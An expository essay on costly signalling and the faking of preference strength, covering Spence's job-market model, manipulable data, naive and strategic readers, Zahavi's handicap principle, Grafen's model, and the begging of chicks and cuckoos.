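# Costly signals and the faking of preference strength

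## What a cost paid in public can and cannot show

A costly signal is an action that costs its sender something and from which an observer infers a hidden trait or desire. In the 1970s, economists developed the theory to explain why employers pay more to people with degrees, and biologists separately developed it to explain ornaments such as the peacock's plumage. Researchers have since applied it to monuments, risk-taking and religious ritual. Most of this work concerns qualities such as ability or health. People also use costly signals to show how much they want something, and they can exaggerate or fake that display once an observer is acting on what it suggests.

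### From a price paid to a value

Someone who pays 8 for a thing presumably values it at 8 or more, since otherwise he would have kept the 8. Effort and risk can also show how much someone values a goal, as when climbers take on El Capitan. *Dangerous Ground* (2022), a study of how one-year-olds understand danger, gives the example of a parent who chases a child along a cliff edge. An onlooker can infer how much the child's safety matters to the parent from the danger the parent accepts. Babies seem to reason this way before they can talk. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) reports an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues about 10-month-olds who watched an agent work hard for one goal, for instance by climbing a steep hill, and refuse to do so for another. The infants expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked for. This inference is sound as long as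 the agent climbs the hill to reach the goal at the top.

In these cases the onlooker learns preference strength, which is how much someone wants an outcome, measured by what they would give up for it. A ranking leaves this out. Two passengers may both prefer the window seat to the aisle, although one would pay 40 for it and the other 1. A vote between window and aisle counts them equally, unlike an auction. An airline that wants to give its last window seat to whoever wants it most needs to know the strengths.

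The sender is the person who makes the display, and the reader is whoever draws a conclusion from it and acts on it. The reader may be an employer, a bank or a piece of software. A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and then acts on the inference. One example is a program that picks songs based on a listener's past choices.

Asking people how strongly they want something is unreliable because the answer is usually cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, whether true or false. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) explain in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* that such a message affects the sender only through what the reader concludes from it. *Issues in Communication Game* states that if every type of sender wants the same response, the reader learns nothing about the sender's type from the message. For example, if two passengers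 want the same window seat, both will say that they want it badly. Cheap talk works much better for rankings. A diner who tells the waiter that he prefers the fish to the lamb has no motive to lie, because he will get whichever he names. Free statements lose their value, and a cost becomes useful, when several people compete for one thing and the reader means to give it to whoever wants it most.

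### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer could tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 1/2, and it adds nothing to what either produces. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** units of education belongs to the more productive group, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. Acquiring *y\** therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker *y\**, so he won't acquire it if *y\** is above 1. It costs a more productive worker only *y\**/2, so she will acquire it if *y\** is below 2. For any *y\** between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's belief turns out to be true and nobody has a reason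 to change. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which different types of people send different signals and so can be told apart.

Spence also described stable states in which everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing, which economists now call pooling equilibria. Suppose half the workers are less productive, and the employer pays the average product, 1.5, to anyone with the required education and 1 to anyone without it. If the requirement is below 0.5 unit, both groups meet it, because each worker would lose more in wages than he saved by skipping it. Since no one applies without the education, the employer never sees evidence against his belief about such people, and a job requirement can persist even though it serves no purpose.

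Even a signal that separates the workers can leave them all worse off. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts them no better and only makes the productive ones spend more. If half the workers are productive, everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling. Under separation, the less productive earn 1 and the productive keep 2 − *y\**/2, which is less than 1.5 whenever *y\** exceeds 1.

### Differential cost and differential benefit

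In Spence's model, the more and less productive groups choose different amounts of education because education costs the less productive group more. This is differential cost, where the same signal costs more for senders who lack the trait. With differential benefit, the signal costs everyone the same, but some senders value the reward more.

A sender who gains *v* if his display succeeds is willing to display *x* units, at a cost of *c* each, as long as *cx* is no more than *v*. His limit is therefore *v*/*c* units. In Spence's example, *v* is 1 for everybody (a wage of 2 instead of 1) and *c* is either 1 or 1/2, so the limits are 1 and 2, which is where Spence's interval comes from. The limits would be the same if each unit cost everyone 1 and the prize were worth 1 to some and 2 to others.

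*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) is a critical review of the biologist Amotz Zahavi's claim that signals are honest because they are wasteful to produce. It notes that theorists have since shown that differential benefits, like differential costs, can keep signals honest. It adds that the costs senders actually pay in equilibrium are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. In Spence's pooling state, everyone pays for education and the employer learns nothing from it, so a cost is not sufficient. A restaurant deposit that is refunded when the diner arrives shows that a cost is not necessary. Diners who mean to come get their money back and so pay nothing, but the deposit still deters people who would book on a whim, because they would lose it if they stayed at home.

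Signals of preference strength work mainly through differential benefit, because the hidden trait is *v* itself. Wanting a concert ticket badly makes the ticket worth more to a fan, but it doesn't usually make a night on the pavement easier. There are exceptions, since a devoted fan may enjoy the company in the queue and so mind the night less. Differences in cost are more common with signals of belief. Joseph Henrich's credibility-enhancing displays, for example, are actions that would be costly to someone who did not hold the belief they profess.

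In Spence's job market, employers can use education as a signal because it is less costly for the people they want to find. The cost of queueing for a ticket has no similar link to how much someone wants it. That cost varies with money, free time and skill, and an observer who cannot see these differences may mistake their effects for desire.

### Two people who want the same good

Suppose that two people want a good, that she values it at 10 and he values it at 4, and that a reader will give it to anyone who bears a certain cost. To begin with, a unit of display costs each of them 1. Any required cost above 4 and up to 10 separates them: she pays and he does not. At 4 or below both pay, and above 10 neither does, so in either case the reader cannot tell them apart. (At exactly 4 or 10 one of them is indifferent, and by convention pays.)

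Even here, the reader learns only a bound on each person's value. If the required cost is 8 and she pays it, she values the good at 8 or more, but the reader can't tell how much more. If he declines, he values it at less than 8. A requirement just above 4 would have separated the two equally well and left her with almost 6 of her 10 instead of 2. But the reader can choose the lowest requirement that works only with some prior idea of how much the good is worth to the person who wants it less.

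Now suppose a unit of display costs the weak wanter only 0.3, while it still costs the strong wanter 1. The unit might be an hour of waiting, if he is retired and she has a job and small children. He now gives up only above 4/0.3, or about 13.3 units, and she still stops at 10, so no required level will attract her and exclude him. A reader who demands 12 units as a precaution will attract only the weak wanter, because the display costs him 3.6 for something worth 4 to him, while it would cost her 12 for something worth 10.

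The signal becomes less useful gradually as his unit cost falls. If a unit costs him 0.5, his limit is 8, and a requirement between 8 and 10 still separates them, although it leaves her less than 2 of the good's value. Once his unit cost falls to 0.4, his limit equals hers and separation is impossible, even though neither of them wants the good any more or less than before.

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a more general form of this problem. People differ in their natural action, which is what they would do without any signalling, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push the action higher. In the model, as the incentive to take higher actions grows, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about what people would naturally do.

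The mathematics is simple in the version that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use. The observed action is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is the natural action, *γ* is the person's gaming ability, *m* is how easily anybody can manipulate the action, and *β* is how strongly the reader's response depends on it. The equation follows from an ordinary trade-off. Each extra unit of *x* brings the person *β* more of what he wants from the reader, while the cost of moving away from the natural action grows with the square of the distance, so he pushes until the next bit of distance costs as much as it brings in. That point lies *mβγ* above where he started.

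In a made-up example, *m* is 1. One person has a natural action of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and another has a natural action of 4 and a gaming ability of 5. If the reader ignores the action (*β* = 0), the two do 6 and 4, and a bystander could rank them correctly. At *β* = 0.5 both do 6.5. At *β* = 1 they do 7 and 9, so the reader's reliance on the action has made it misleading, with the person with the weaker inclination well ahead.

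### When the reader's belief is worth something

So far the sender has wanted only the good, but very often he also gains from the impression he makes. Suppose costs are again equal at 1 per unit, and the good is a place on a training course. He values the place at 4, as before, but his manager gives the best assignments to people who seem keen, and a reputation for keenness is worth 5 to him. He will now put 8 units of effort into getting the place, since the place and the reputation are together worth 9 to him. The manager may conclude from this effort that the course is worth at least 8 to the sender, which is twice its true value to him.

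A manager who reasons like this is a naive reader, one who assumes that the sender acts as if nobody were drawing conclusions. A strategic reader allows for the sender's wish to influence the conclusion. The general rule for a strategic reader is that a payment bounds the sender's total gain, and the total includes whatever the sender gets because the reader believes him. If *r* stands for that extra gain, then *cx* is at most *v* + *r*, and so

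*v* ≥ *cx* − *r*.

Here the strategic manager subtracts the value of the reputation, 5, from the payment of 8 and concludes that the course is worth at least 3 to the employee, which is true but not very informative. If the reputation had been worth 8 or more, the payment would have shown nothing about the course.

The rule also explains why some costly acts remain good evidence even though people could in principle fake them. Spence gives home ownership as an example in the market for loans. An applicant could buy a house just to impress a lender, but people don't do this because a house costs far more than they could gain from the lender's good opinion. In the notation above, *r* is small compared with *cx*, so subtracting it leaves nearly the whole payment.

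A gain from reputation does not by itself prevent separation. If both people in the example gain 5 when the reader thinks them keen, his limit rises from 4 to 9 and hers from 10 to 15. A requirement of 8, which used to separate them, now pools them, but one above 9 and up to 15 would separate them again. The reader has to know that the limits have moved, and the strong wanter has to meet a higher requirement for the same recognition. Unequal gains are harder to deal with. If a reputation for keenness is worth 7 to him and nothing to her, his limit is 11 and hers is 10, and raising the requirement only brings back the perverse result in which only the weak wanter meets it.

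### Naive and strategic readers

Kartik and colleagues give reasons to think that inflation (behaving so that a reader infers a stronger preference than the sender has) may persist even after readers learn to expect it. They study a sender who wants readers to believe a figure is higher than it is, such as a financial analyst recommending a stock, in cases where lying has some cost or where some readers take every message literally. In equilibrium the sender overstates, strategic readers infer the truth from the message, and naive readers are deceived.

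Suppose the analyst wants investors to think, on average, that the stock is worth 2 more than it is. Half of them are strategic and see through him, so he has to overstate by 4 to mislead the naive half by 4 and bring the average error to 2. The more investors see through him, the more he has to overstate, and the more he misleads the remaining naive ones. If he gave an honest figure instead, the strategic investors would still expect an overstatement of 4 and would mark it down by 4. Investors would then undervalue the stock by 2 on average, so he keeps overstating even though half of them understand what he is doing.

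Strategic readers can decode messages this way only if they know how much exaggeration to subtract. The scale also matters. In Kartik and colleagues' model, messages reveal every value of the reported quantity only if it has no upper limit. If it has one, they fully reveal values only up to some point below it. Five-star ratings have such a limit, so mildly and strongly enthusiastic reviewers would probably both give five stars.

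The strategic reader is worse off when people differ in their ability to game the signal and he cannot observe that ability, because no single correction suits everyone. Frankel and Kartik describe a reader who learns from data in this situation. A naive reader estimates the relation between action and natural inclination before anyone has a reason to manipulate. In their illustration, he finds a coefficient of 1 and responds accordingly. People adjust their actions to his response, and the relation weakens. If he keeps re-estimating and updating his response, he may settle at 0.7, where his response matches the data it produces. Most people would stop there, since any other response would fit his current data less well.

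Frankel and Kartik prove that he should go lower still, to perhaps 0.6. He would then be underusing the evidence, since a fresh estimate would give about 0.75, and he would be tempted to respond more strongly. But people manipulate less because less depends on it, so the evidence is better. A small step down from 0.7, the best fit, barely worsens the fit but already improves the data. He does have to keep to the weaker response even when the data would justify a stronger one. A dominant search engine might manage that, but one bank among many probably could not, because a competitor that made full use of credit scores would have the advantage.

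Whether people exaggerate or hide how much they want something depends on how the observer will use that information. A shop that sets prices from browsing histories gives its customers a reason to look indifferent, and Frankel and Kartik mention consumers who imitate people with a low willingness to pay. When an observer gives something desirable to those who appear to want it most, people are likely to exaggerate how much they want it.

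To apply the rule *v* ≥ *cx* − *r*, a reader has to estimate *c*, *x* and *r*, and a display can mislead the reader about each. The signal may cost this sender less than the reader supposes, as a long letter of application does when the sender has software to write it; *c* is then lower than the reader thinks. The reader's own reaction may compensate the sender, as when a listener sits through songs today so that a recommender will choose better ones tomorrow; the reader then underestimates *r*. Or the sender may never have borne the cost, as when someone groans and staggers under an empty box. In that case *x* is close to zero, and better estimates of *c* and *r* will not help. The reader has to check whether the sender bore the cost at all. A ticket office can count the money, and an employer can telephone the university, but a reader who sees only the groaning has only cheap talk to go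 on.

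## Animal displays: showy ornaments and begging chicks

Biologists first studied honest display in ornaments such as the peacock's train. An ornament advertises quality, meaning whatever makes a male worth choosing as a mate. A begging chick advertises how much it needs food, which is closer to preference strength. But the theory of begging grew out of the theory of ornaments, and a dispute about whether signals are honest because they are costly carried over with it.

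### Zahavi's handicap

Darwin argued that an ornament which endangers a male can still spread if it wins him enough mates. He did not explain why females should prefer ornamented males. Ronald Fisher later suggested that such a preference could reinforce itself, because a female who picks a showy male has showy sons, who attract the next generation of females. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed instead that females choose the ornament because it is dangerous. As Penn and Számadó recount, he called it "a kind of test imposed on the individual". A peacock that has lived to breed with a long train has passed the test, so the peahen who picks him gets a mate of proven quality, though one burdened by his train.

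Suppose that a hundred strong and a hundred weak males all grow long trains, and that the trains kill half of the strong and three quarters of the weak. Fifty of the 75 survivors are strong, so a female who picks one at random has a two in three chance of a strong mate, up from one in two. She learns something from the trains only because they kill a larger share of the weak. If they killed half of each group, her chance would still be one in two.

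John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1976 that a female who chooses a handicapped male has offspring that inherit his handicap along with his quality, and that it was not obvious which effect would be larger. Three early mathematical models all contradicted Zahavi, including one in which daughters inherited their father's quality without his ornament. Richard Dawkins objected that if selection favoured handicaps for their own sake, it ought to produce males with one leg and one eye.

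Zahavi defended himself by proposing that signals evolve under a special "signal selection" that favours waste, but he never supplied a mechanism for it. In a two-page letter of 1977, he also argued that each male adjusts his ornament to his condition, and that the same ornament is less of a burden to a male in good condition. If so, the signal can work without killing the weak males, because they grow shorter trains.

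### Grafen's model

Grafen (1990) put the argument into mathematics in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. Each male has a true quality *q*, which he cannot change and females cannot see. He chooses his level of advertising *a* by a rule *A*(*q*). A female sees only *a* and infers his quality as *p* by a rule *P*(*a*). The male's fitness (roughly, the number of offspring he can expect) falls as *a* rises and increases with *p*. The female loses fitness whenever *p* differs from *q*.

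Grafen looked for a pair of rules that is evolutionarily stable, which means that no male and no female could do better with a different rule while everyone else kept to these. Write *w*₁ for the change in a male's fitness from one more unit of advertising, which is negative, and *w*₂ for the change from one more unit of perceived quality, which is positive. At his best level the two effects of advertising slightly more cancel out:

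*w*₁ + *w*₂*P*′(*a*) = 0, or *P*′(*a*) = −*w*₁/*w*₂.

Here *P*′(*a*) is how much a further unit of advertising raises the female's estimate of the male's quality. The ratio −*w*₁/*w*₂ is the rise in her estimate needed to offset the cost of that unit to him. Grafen's condition for honesty is that this ratio is smaller for better males. Better males then advertise more, so females can infer quality from the display. Either a lower marginal cost or a higher marginal benefit for better males can satisfy the condition, although Grafen's wording mainly emphasizes cost.

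He also argued in the other direction, from the existence of a stable signal to its properties. Females would ignore an uninformative signal, so a stable signal must be informative, and females will have adjusted their rule for interpreting it until they read it correctly. A male who advertised slightly more would then raise their opinion of him. Since he doesn't, the extra advertising must harm him at least as much as their higher opinion would help him. Better males do advertise more, so the same increase must harm them less.

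In Grafen's worked example a male's chance of surviving to breed is *q* raised to the power *a*. Because *q* lies between 0 and 1, more advertising means a lower chance. The number of mates he gets if he survives is a power of *p*. With *p*³, a worst male of quality 0.2 and a minimum advertising level of 1, the stable rule is

*A*(*q*) = 1 − 3 ln(ln *q* / ln 0.2),

which gives these values for three males:

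| Quality | Advertising | Chance of surviving | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.085 | 0.0054 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 | 0.109 |

If the middle male advertised at 6.9, females would mistake him for the best male, and he would have eight times as many mates if he survived. But his chance of surviving would drop below 0.002, and his fitness would fall to 0.0009, a sixth of what he gets by advertising honestly. If the best male cut his advertising to 2.7, he would be much more likely to survive, but females would mistake him for the middle male, and his fitness would fall from 0.109 to about 0.035.

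The example also shows why field data on ornaments are hard to interpret. The best male advertises nearly seven times as much as the worst, yet survives slightly more often. Grafen warned that at a stable state, display size, true quality and overall fitness should all rise together, so a naturalist who finds that long-tailed males do well has not shown that long tails do no harm.

Males also have to advertise more when there are worse males below them. Each male must advertise enough that the male just below him would not benefit from imitating him, and that male must do the same to deter the next one down. In this example, as the quality of the worst male approaches zero, the advertising of all the others grows without limit.

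### The case against the handicap reading

Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi, and most biologists agreed. Maynard Smith apologised publicly for his scepticism, and Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. Penn and Számadó think Grafen's conclusion was mistaken. They argue that he modelled the idea in Zahavi's 1977 letter, that males adjust their ornaments to their condition, rather than the 1975 handicap principle.

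Penn and Számadó dispute Grafen's statement that males incur higher advertising costs than they need to. They argue that these costs aren't wasted, because in Grafen's model a male who advertised less would attract fewer mates and have fewer offspring. A male invests as much as benefits him, as a tree does when it grows tall enough to reach the light. Penn and Számadó also object to Grafen's statement that selection favours the signal "because it reduces the fitness of its bearer". Grafen qualified this in his next sentence, explaining that the signal reduces one component of fitness but more than makes up for it in another. Penn and Számadó argue that this correction leaves little of Zahavi's claim that selection favours costs for their own sake.

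Their main argument is that the potential cost of lying keeps signals honest. The middle male in the table stays honest because a lie would cut his fitness to a sixth, a loss he never suffers because he doesn't lie. Grafen's equations constrain the marginal cost, which is the cost of the next unit of display, but they don't require the total cost to be positive. Penn and Számadó trace the positive total in Grafen's results to a separate assumption that the worst male's signalling cost is zero, from which the other males' costs rise.

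Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, agrees that Zahavi used "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some incompatible with Darwinian logic. But he adds that some researchers took Grafen's model as the new standard for what the hypothesis means. To that extent, the dispute is over terminology. Whether an honest signaller must bear any cost is a separate question that can be answered mathematically.

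### Honest signals that cost nothing

In 1985 Magnus Enquist had already described honest signals that take no effort to give. In his model two animals compete for a resource, and each can give a call that means "strong" or one that means "weak". A weak animal that gives the strong call will scare off other weak ones, but it will sometimes meet a strong opponent and have to fight. If the expected damage exceeds the expected gain, weak animals give the weak call.

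Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general case. Let *a* now stand for the amount of some resource that a signaller asks for, and *ẑ* for the amount that a receiver does best to give to a signaller of quality *q*. The signaller's benefit *B*(*q*, *a*) usually goes on rising beyond *ẑ*, so he would like to ask for more. Honesty needs a second function *T*(*q*, *a*), the trade-off, that changes his fitness so that it peaks at exactly *ẑ*. If the two add up to his fitness, the conditions at *a* = *ẑ* are

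*B*′ + *T*′ = 0 and *B*″ + *T*″ < 0,

where the primes stand for rates of change as *a* increases. The first condition says that whatever he would gain by asking for slightly more, he would lose through the trade-off. The second makes the point a peak and not a trough. Close to *ẑ*, every trade-off that satisfies both has the form

*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′·(*a* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″ + *ε*)(*a* − *ẑ*)² + …,

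where *ε* is any positive number. *D*(*q*) is the value of *T* at the honest point, so it is what an honest signaller pays or receives for the signal. It appears in neither condition, because a constant has no slope, and so it can be negative, zero or positive. Where benefit and trade-off multiply, as survival and mating success do in Grafen's example, Számadó and colleagues reach the same conclusion. These are conditions on small exaggerations, and a stable signal must make large ones unprofitable as well.

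Suppose signallers are either weak or strong, and a favourable response is worth 2 to both types. If a weak animal loses 3 by calling loudly, it stays quiet, because the response would make up only 2 of that. A strong animal calls if it loses 1 by calling, loses nothing, or gains 1 whatever the response, perhaps because calling warms it up. In all three cases, the loud call identifies the strong. If both types lose 1 by calling, both call and the receiver learns nothing, although the strong lose as much as they did in the first case.

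In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) describe a 2022 laboratory experiment that tested this on people. The experimenters paired signallers with receivers at random and assigned each signaller a low or high quality. The signaller sent a low or high signal to ask for a resource, and the receiver granted or refused it. Depending on the treatment, the high signal cost high-quality signallers money, cost them nothing or earned them money. The experimenters independently varied whether switching to the high signal had no consequence, was equally bad for both types, or was worse for low-quality signallers. Signals were honest whenever switching was worse for low-quality signallers, regardless of what the high signal cost or earned high-quality ones. Without that difference, a cost did not make signals honest.

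The experiment separates two quantities that usually go together in nature. But the experimenters set the payoffs, so it shows how people respond to such incentives but not which incentives birds face.

### When a cost should appear all the same

If an honest signal can have any cost, the extravagance of some ornaments still needs explaining. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts from the fact that most ornaments first had another use. A swallow steers with its tail, and the best tail length for flying may be greater for a stronger bird. Females could then use tail length to judge strength before any male grew a longer tail to impress them.

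Once females choose mates by tail length, each male gains by growing his tail somewhat longer than is best for flying. How much longer depends on how steeply the best length for flying rises with quality. If it rises steeply, then to pass for a strong male, a weak one would need a tail far too long for him, so strong males face little risk of imitation. If it rises gently, a weak male needs only a slightly longer tail to pass for a strong one, so strong males have to exaggerate to stay ahead.

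In the model, a male's fitness falls along a bell curve as his tail length moves away from the best length for flying. With the other scales set to 1 and the slope written as *s*, the exaggeration of high-quality males approaches 1/*s*. At a slope of 2, it approaches half a unit, and such a male loses about 12% of the fitness he would have with the same reputation and an ideal tail. The loss is about 39% at a slope of 1 and 86% at a slope of 0.5. The harm from signalling can therefore range from almost none to ruinous within one model. Biernaskie and colleagues find that the signals are honest throughout, because the same tail is always further from the ideal for a worse male.

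This is a good reply to the view that the 2023 result means honest signals will usually have low costs. Számadó and colleagues showed that *D*(*q*) can vary freely in principle. Biernaskie and colleagues derive its value from a plausible history in which the signaller bears some cost whenever he exaggerates at all, and bears the most where a fake would otherwise cost little. Their model does not support Zahavi's claim that selection favours waste, and they agree with the critics that honesty depends on the cost of faking. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to keep using the word "handicap".

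### The Sir Philip Sidney game

For a chick's begging to be worth answering, the chick must be hungry but need not be strong. Hungry chicks differ from full ones mainly in how much they would gain from the same food. This is differential benefit, as in the queue for concert tickets.

Maynard Smith's *Honest signalling: the Philip Sidney game* (1991) takes its name from the Elizabethan poet, who is said to have lain wounded at Zutphen and given his water to a dying soldier whose need was greater. In the game, one player holds a resource that the other may or may not badly need. Only the second player knows whether he needs it badly, and he can send a costly signal.

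Suppose that food raises a hungry chick's chance of survival by 0.6 and a well-fed chick's by 0.1, and that begging lowers either chick's chance by 0.2. If the parent feeds every chick that begs, a hungry chick gains 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 by begging. A well-fed chick would lose 0.1, so it stays silent. Only the hungry chick begs as long as begging lowers the chance of survival by between 0.1 and 0.6. With a smaller reduction both chicks would beg, and with a larger one neither would.

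The parent must also have a reason to feed a hungry chick and refuse a well-fed one. Parent and chick share half their genes, so selection favors each valuing the other's survival half as much as its own. If giving up the food lowers the parent's survival by 0.1, feeding a hungry chick is worth 0.6/2 − 0.1 = 0.2 to her and feeding a well-fed one is worth 0.1/2 − 0.1 = −0.05, so she does best to feed only hungry chicks.

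The chick discounts in the same way. Its meal costs its parent 0.1, which counts as 0.05 against it, so the range of costs that separate the two becomes 0.05 to 0.55. In symbols, if food is worth *h* to a hungry chick and *f* to a well-fed one, *d* is the parent's loss and *k* the relatedness, then a begging cost *c* separates them when

*f* − *kd* < *c* < *h* − *kd*.

If the parent's loss were 0.25, the lower limit would be 0.1 − 0.125, which is below zero. A well-fed chick would then rather leave the food with its parent, so begging would be honest even without a cost. The parent would still feed a hungry chick, since half of 0.6 exceeds 0.25. Begging needs a cost to be honest only when a well-fed chick would otherwise take food that its parent would rather keep.

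### Godfray's model

Charles Godfray's *Signalling of need by offspring to their parents* (1991) replaces the two kinds of chick with a continuous range of need, and lets the parent decide how much food to give. Feeding one chick more leaves less for later offspring. The parent is equally related to all of them, but the chick is more closely related to itself than to its future siblings, so it wants more than the parent wants to give. In Godfray's stable state, needier chicks beg harder and parents give more to chicks that beg harder, but begging lowers a chick's fitness enough that it doesn't gain by overstating its need.

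A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the cost does this. Suppose a chick with need *n* values its first bit of food at *n* per unit, and this value falls by 1 with each unit it eats. For each unit she gives, the parent loses 2 in future offspring. She stops when the next unit is worth only 2 to the chick, so she gives *n* − 2 units. The chick values its future full siblings half as much as itself, so it wants food until the next unit is worth only 1, which is one unit more.

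If the begging needed to obtain each unit costs the chick 1, the chick stops when the next unit is worth 2, which is where its parent would have stopped. A chick with need 6 begs for 4 units and a chick with need 3 begs for 1, and neither gains by asking for more. The cost per unit equals the difference between how much the parent and the chick value the future siblings. If those siblings will have another father, the chick counts them at a quarter instead of a half, and the required cost rises to 1.5. Chicks should therefore beg harder when they are less closely related to the siblings they compete with.

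In this version, a unit of begging has the same cost for every chick. The chick with need 6 bears a cost of 4 to get its food and the chick with need 3 bears a cost of 1, so the neediest bear the highest cost. Számadó and colleagues also apply their result to Godfray's model and find stable states in which honest begging has no cost or is beneficial. These states require the trade-off to vary with the chick's condition, so that the same cries do less harm to a hungry chick than to a full one that imitates it. When the cost per unit is the same for all chicks, the slope that keeps them honest also determines how much more begging costs the needy than the others.

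This limits how far free honest signals can help someone judge how strongly others want something. If two individuals face the same sacrifice, and the one who wants the prize less would accept it for nothing, whoever signals the stronger want must make an extra sacrifice to do so.

### When honesty costs more than it is worth

Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann found in *Signalling among relatives* (1997) that costly signals, even when honest, can leave both chick and parent worse off than they would be with no signal.

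Using the numbers above, suppose half of all chicks are hungry, the parent again loses 0.1 by feeding a chick, and each counts the other's gains and losses at half weight. Without a signal, the parent does best to feed every chick, because the average gain from food is 0.35 and half of that exceeds 0.1. The average chick then gains 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 overall, and the parent gains 0.175 − 0.1 = 0.075. With honest begging, only the hungry half beg and eat, and each loses 0.2 by begging. The average chick then gains 0.175 and the parent 0.05, so both do worse than without the signal.

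Neither the chick nor its parent gains by abandoning this system alone. A hungry chick that keeps quiet goes without food, because its parent takes silence to mean that it is full. A parent that ignored begging would lose accurate information about the chick's hunger without saving the chick the effort of begging.

If begging cost 0.06, just enough to keep well-fed chicks quiet, the parent would gain 0.085, more than she gets by feeding every chick, but the chicks would still be worse off. A costly signal of need is useful to both sides when the receiver would otherwise refuse everyone. For example, if only one chick in ten is hungry, a parent who can't tell which ones are does best to feed none of them. Honest begging at a cost of 0.2 then raises the average chick's score from 0 to 0.035 and the parent's from 0 to 0.01.

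### What begging chicks do

To test whether begging tracks hunger, biologists withhold food from chicks for a measured time and record how they call, gape and stretch. Rebecca Kilner and Rufus Johnstone reviewed this work in *Begging the question* (1997). Chicks generally begged more the longer they had gone without food, and parents responded by bringing more.

The pattern is not universal. Shana Caro and colleagues compared 143 bird species in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (2016). In about a quarter of the species, parents ignored begging, and in some they fed the biggest chicks, which begged less. Where food was plentiful and predictable, chicks in poor condition begged more and parents favoured them. Where food was scarce or unpredictable, parents relied more on size. This makes sense if a parent who can't raise the whole brood does better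 to feed the chicks most likely to survive, because need is then no longer a guide to where food will do the most good.

Begging adds little to a chick's measured energy use. In 1996, John McCarty's *The energetic cost of begging in nestling passerines* and a study of tree swallows by Susan Leech and Marty Leonard both measured chicks' oxygen use in chambers. Begging chicks burned energy at about 1.3 times the resting rate, so a chick that begged for three minutes in every hour would add only about 1.5% to its resting energy use. Számadó and colleagues list begging calls, along with the peacock's train and deer antlers, among the textbook examples of costly signals for which researchers failed to find the predicted costs.

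Other costs may be larger. In *A growth cost of begging in captive canary chicks* (2001), Kilner made some chicks beg for longer than their siblings for the same amount of food, and those chicks gained less weight. Leonard and colleagues looked for a similar effect in tree swallows in 2003 and did not find one. Begging can also attract predators. David Haskell (1994) placed artificial nests with eggs in a forest and played recorded begging calls at some of them. Predators raided more of the calling nests than the silent ones on the ground, but the calls made little difference in trees.

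These results do not settle whether cost keeps begging honest. In the worked example, the well-fed chick stays silent at any cost above 0.05, so a small cost is enough if a full chick has little to gain. Energy use alone does not measure either the cost of extra begging to a well-fed chick or the benefit of the extra food, so a direct test would have to measure both in the same units.

The evidence on whether chicks exaggerate is better. In *Experimental evidence for offspring learning in parent-offspring communication* (2000), Hagit Kedar and colleagues raised house sparrow chicks by hand, feeding some as soon as they begged weakly and others only when they begged hard. The second group came to beg more intensely than the first at the same level of hunger. A parent comparing the two groups would think the second was hungrier, though they differed only in how their begging had been rewarded.

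Competition seems to have a similar effect over evolutionary time. In *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* (2016), Caro, Stuart West and Ashleigh Griffin compared 60 species and found that begging reflected chicks' condition less accurately in species whose chicks faced more competition from present or future siblings. This fits the Sidney game, in which a chick weighs its own gain against the harm to its relatives and gives that harm less weight when they are less closely related.

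A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest. It throws out the eggs of its hosts, often reed warblers, and grows up alone. Nicholas Davies, Kilner and David Noble reported in 1998 that the hosts fed it about as fast as a whole brood of their own young. They then put a single blackbird or song thrush chick of about the cuckoo's size into reed warbler nests, and the hosts brought it less food. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the cuckoo's rapid begging calls, the hosts brought the substitute chick as much as they would bring a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect. The cuckoo does need a lot of food, so its calls match its appetite, but the hosts respond as though several of their own chicks were hungry.

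### Honesty and deception together

Számadó, Zachar and Penn want a single theory, which they call signalling trade-off theory, to explain cases like the canary's and the cuckoo's. On this account, signals are honest when animals in different condition get different returns from the same investment. When the returns are the same, all the animals do best to send the same signal, and mimics can flourish. For example, an edible butterfly will copy a poisonous species' wing pattern if it gets the same return from the same investment in growing it.

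The same reasoning applies to animals close to death. A male normally holds back from courtship that might kill him, because he would lose his later breeding seasons. If he is unlikely to survive to those seasons, he has little to lose, and some studies find that such males court harder than their condition would suggest. A female who takes the effort as a sign of vigour will be wrong. In Spence's job-market model, the male has become a low-quality sender with a low signalling cost.

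Dishonest signals can also be costly. Számadó and colleagues give the example of a bird that feigns a broken wing and so draws a predator to itself. They predict that dishonest signals will be as costly as honest ones. If so, an onlooker cannot tell them apart by measuring the effort. István Zachar, quoted in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, says the question is what this particular sender would have to give up doing to fake the signal.

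Looking for the trade-off is better than looking at the size of the cost, but it is hard to do. Every stable honest signal under a conflict of interest must have some trade-off that makes lying unprofitable, so a biologist who finds an honest signal and infers a trade-off has not tested the theory. To test it, she has to change the trade-off and see whether honesty changes too, as experimenters did with people in 2022. In birds, this means measuring survival and reproduction when they give false signals that they don't normally give.

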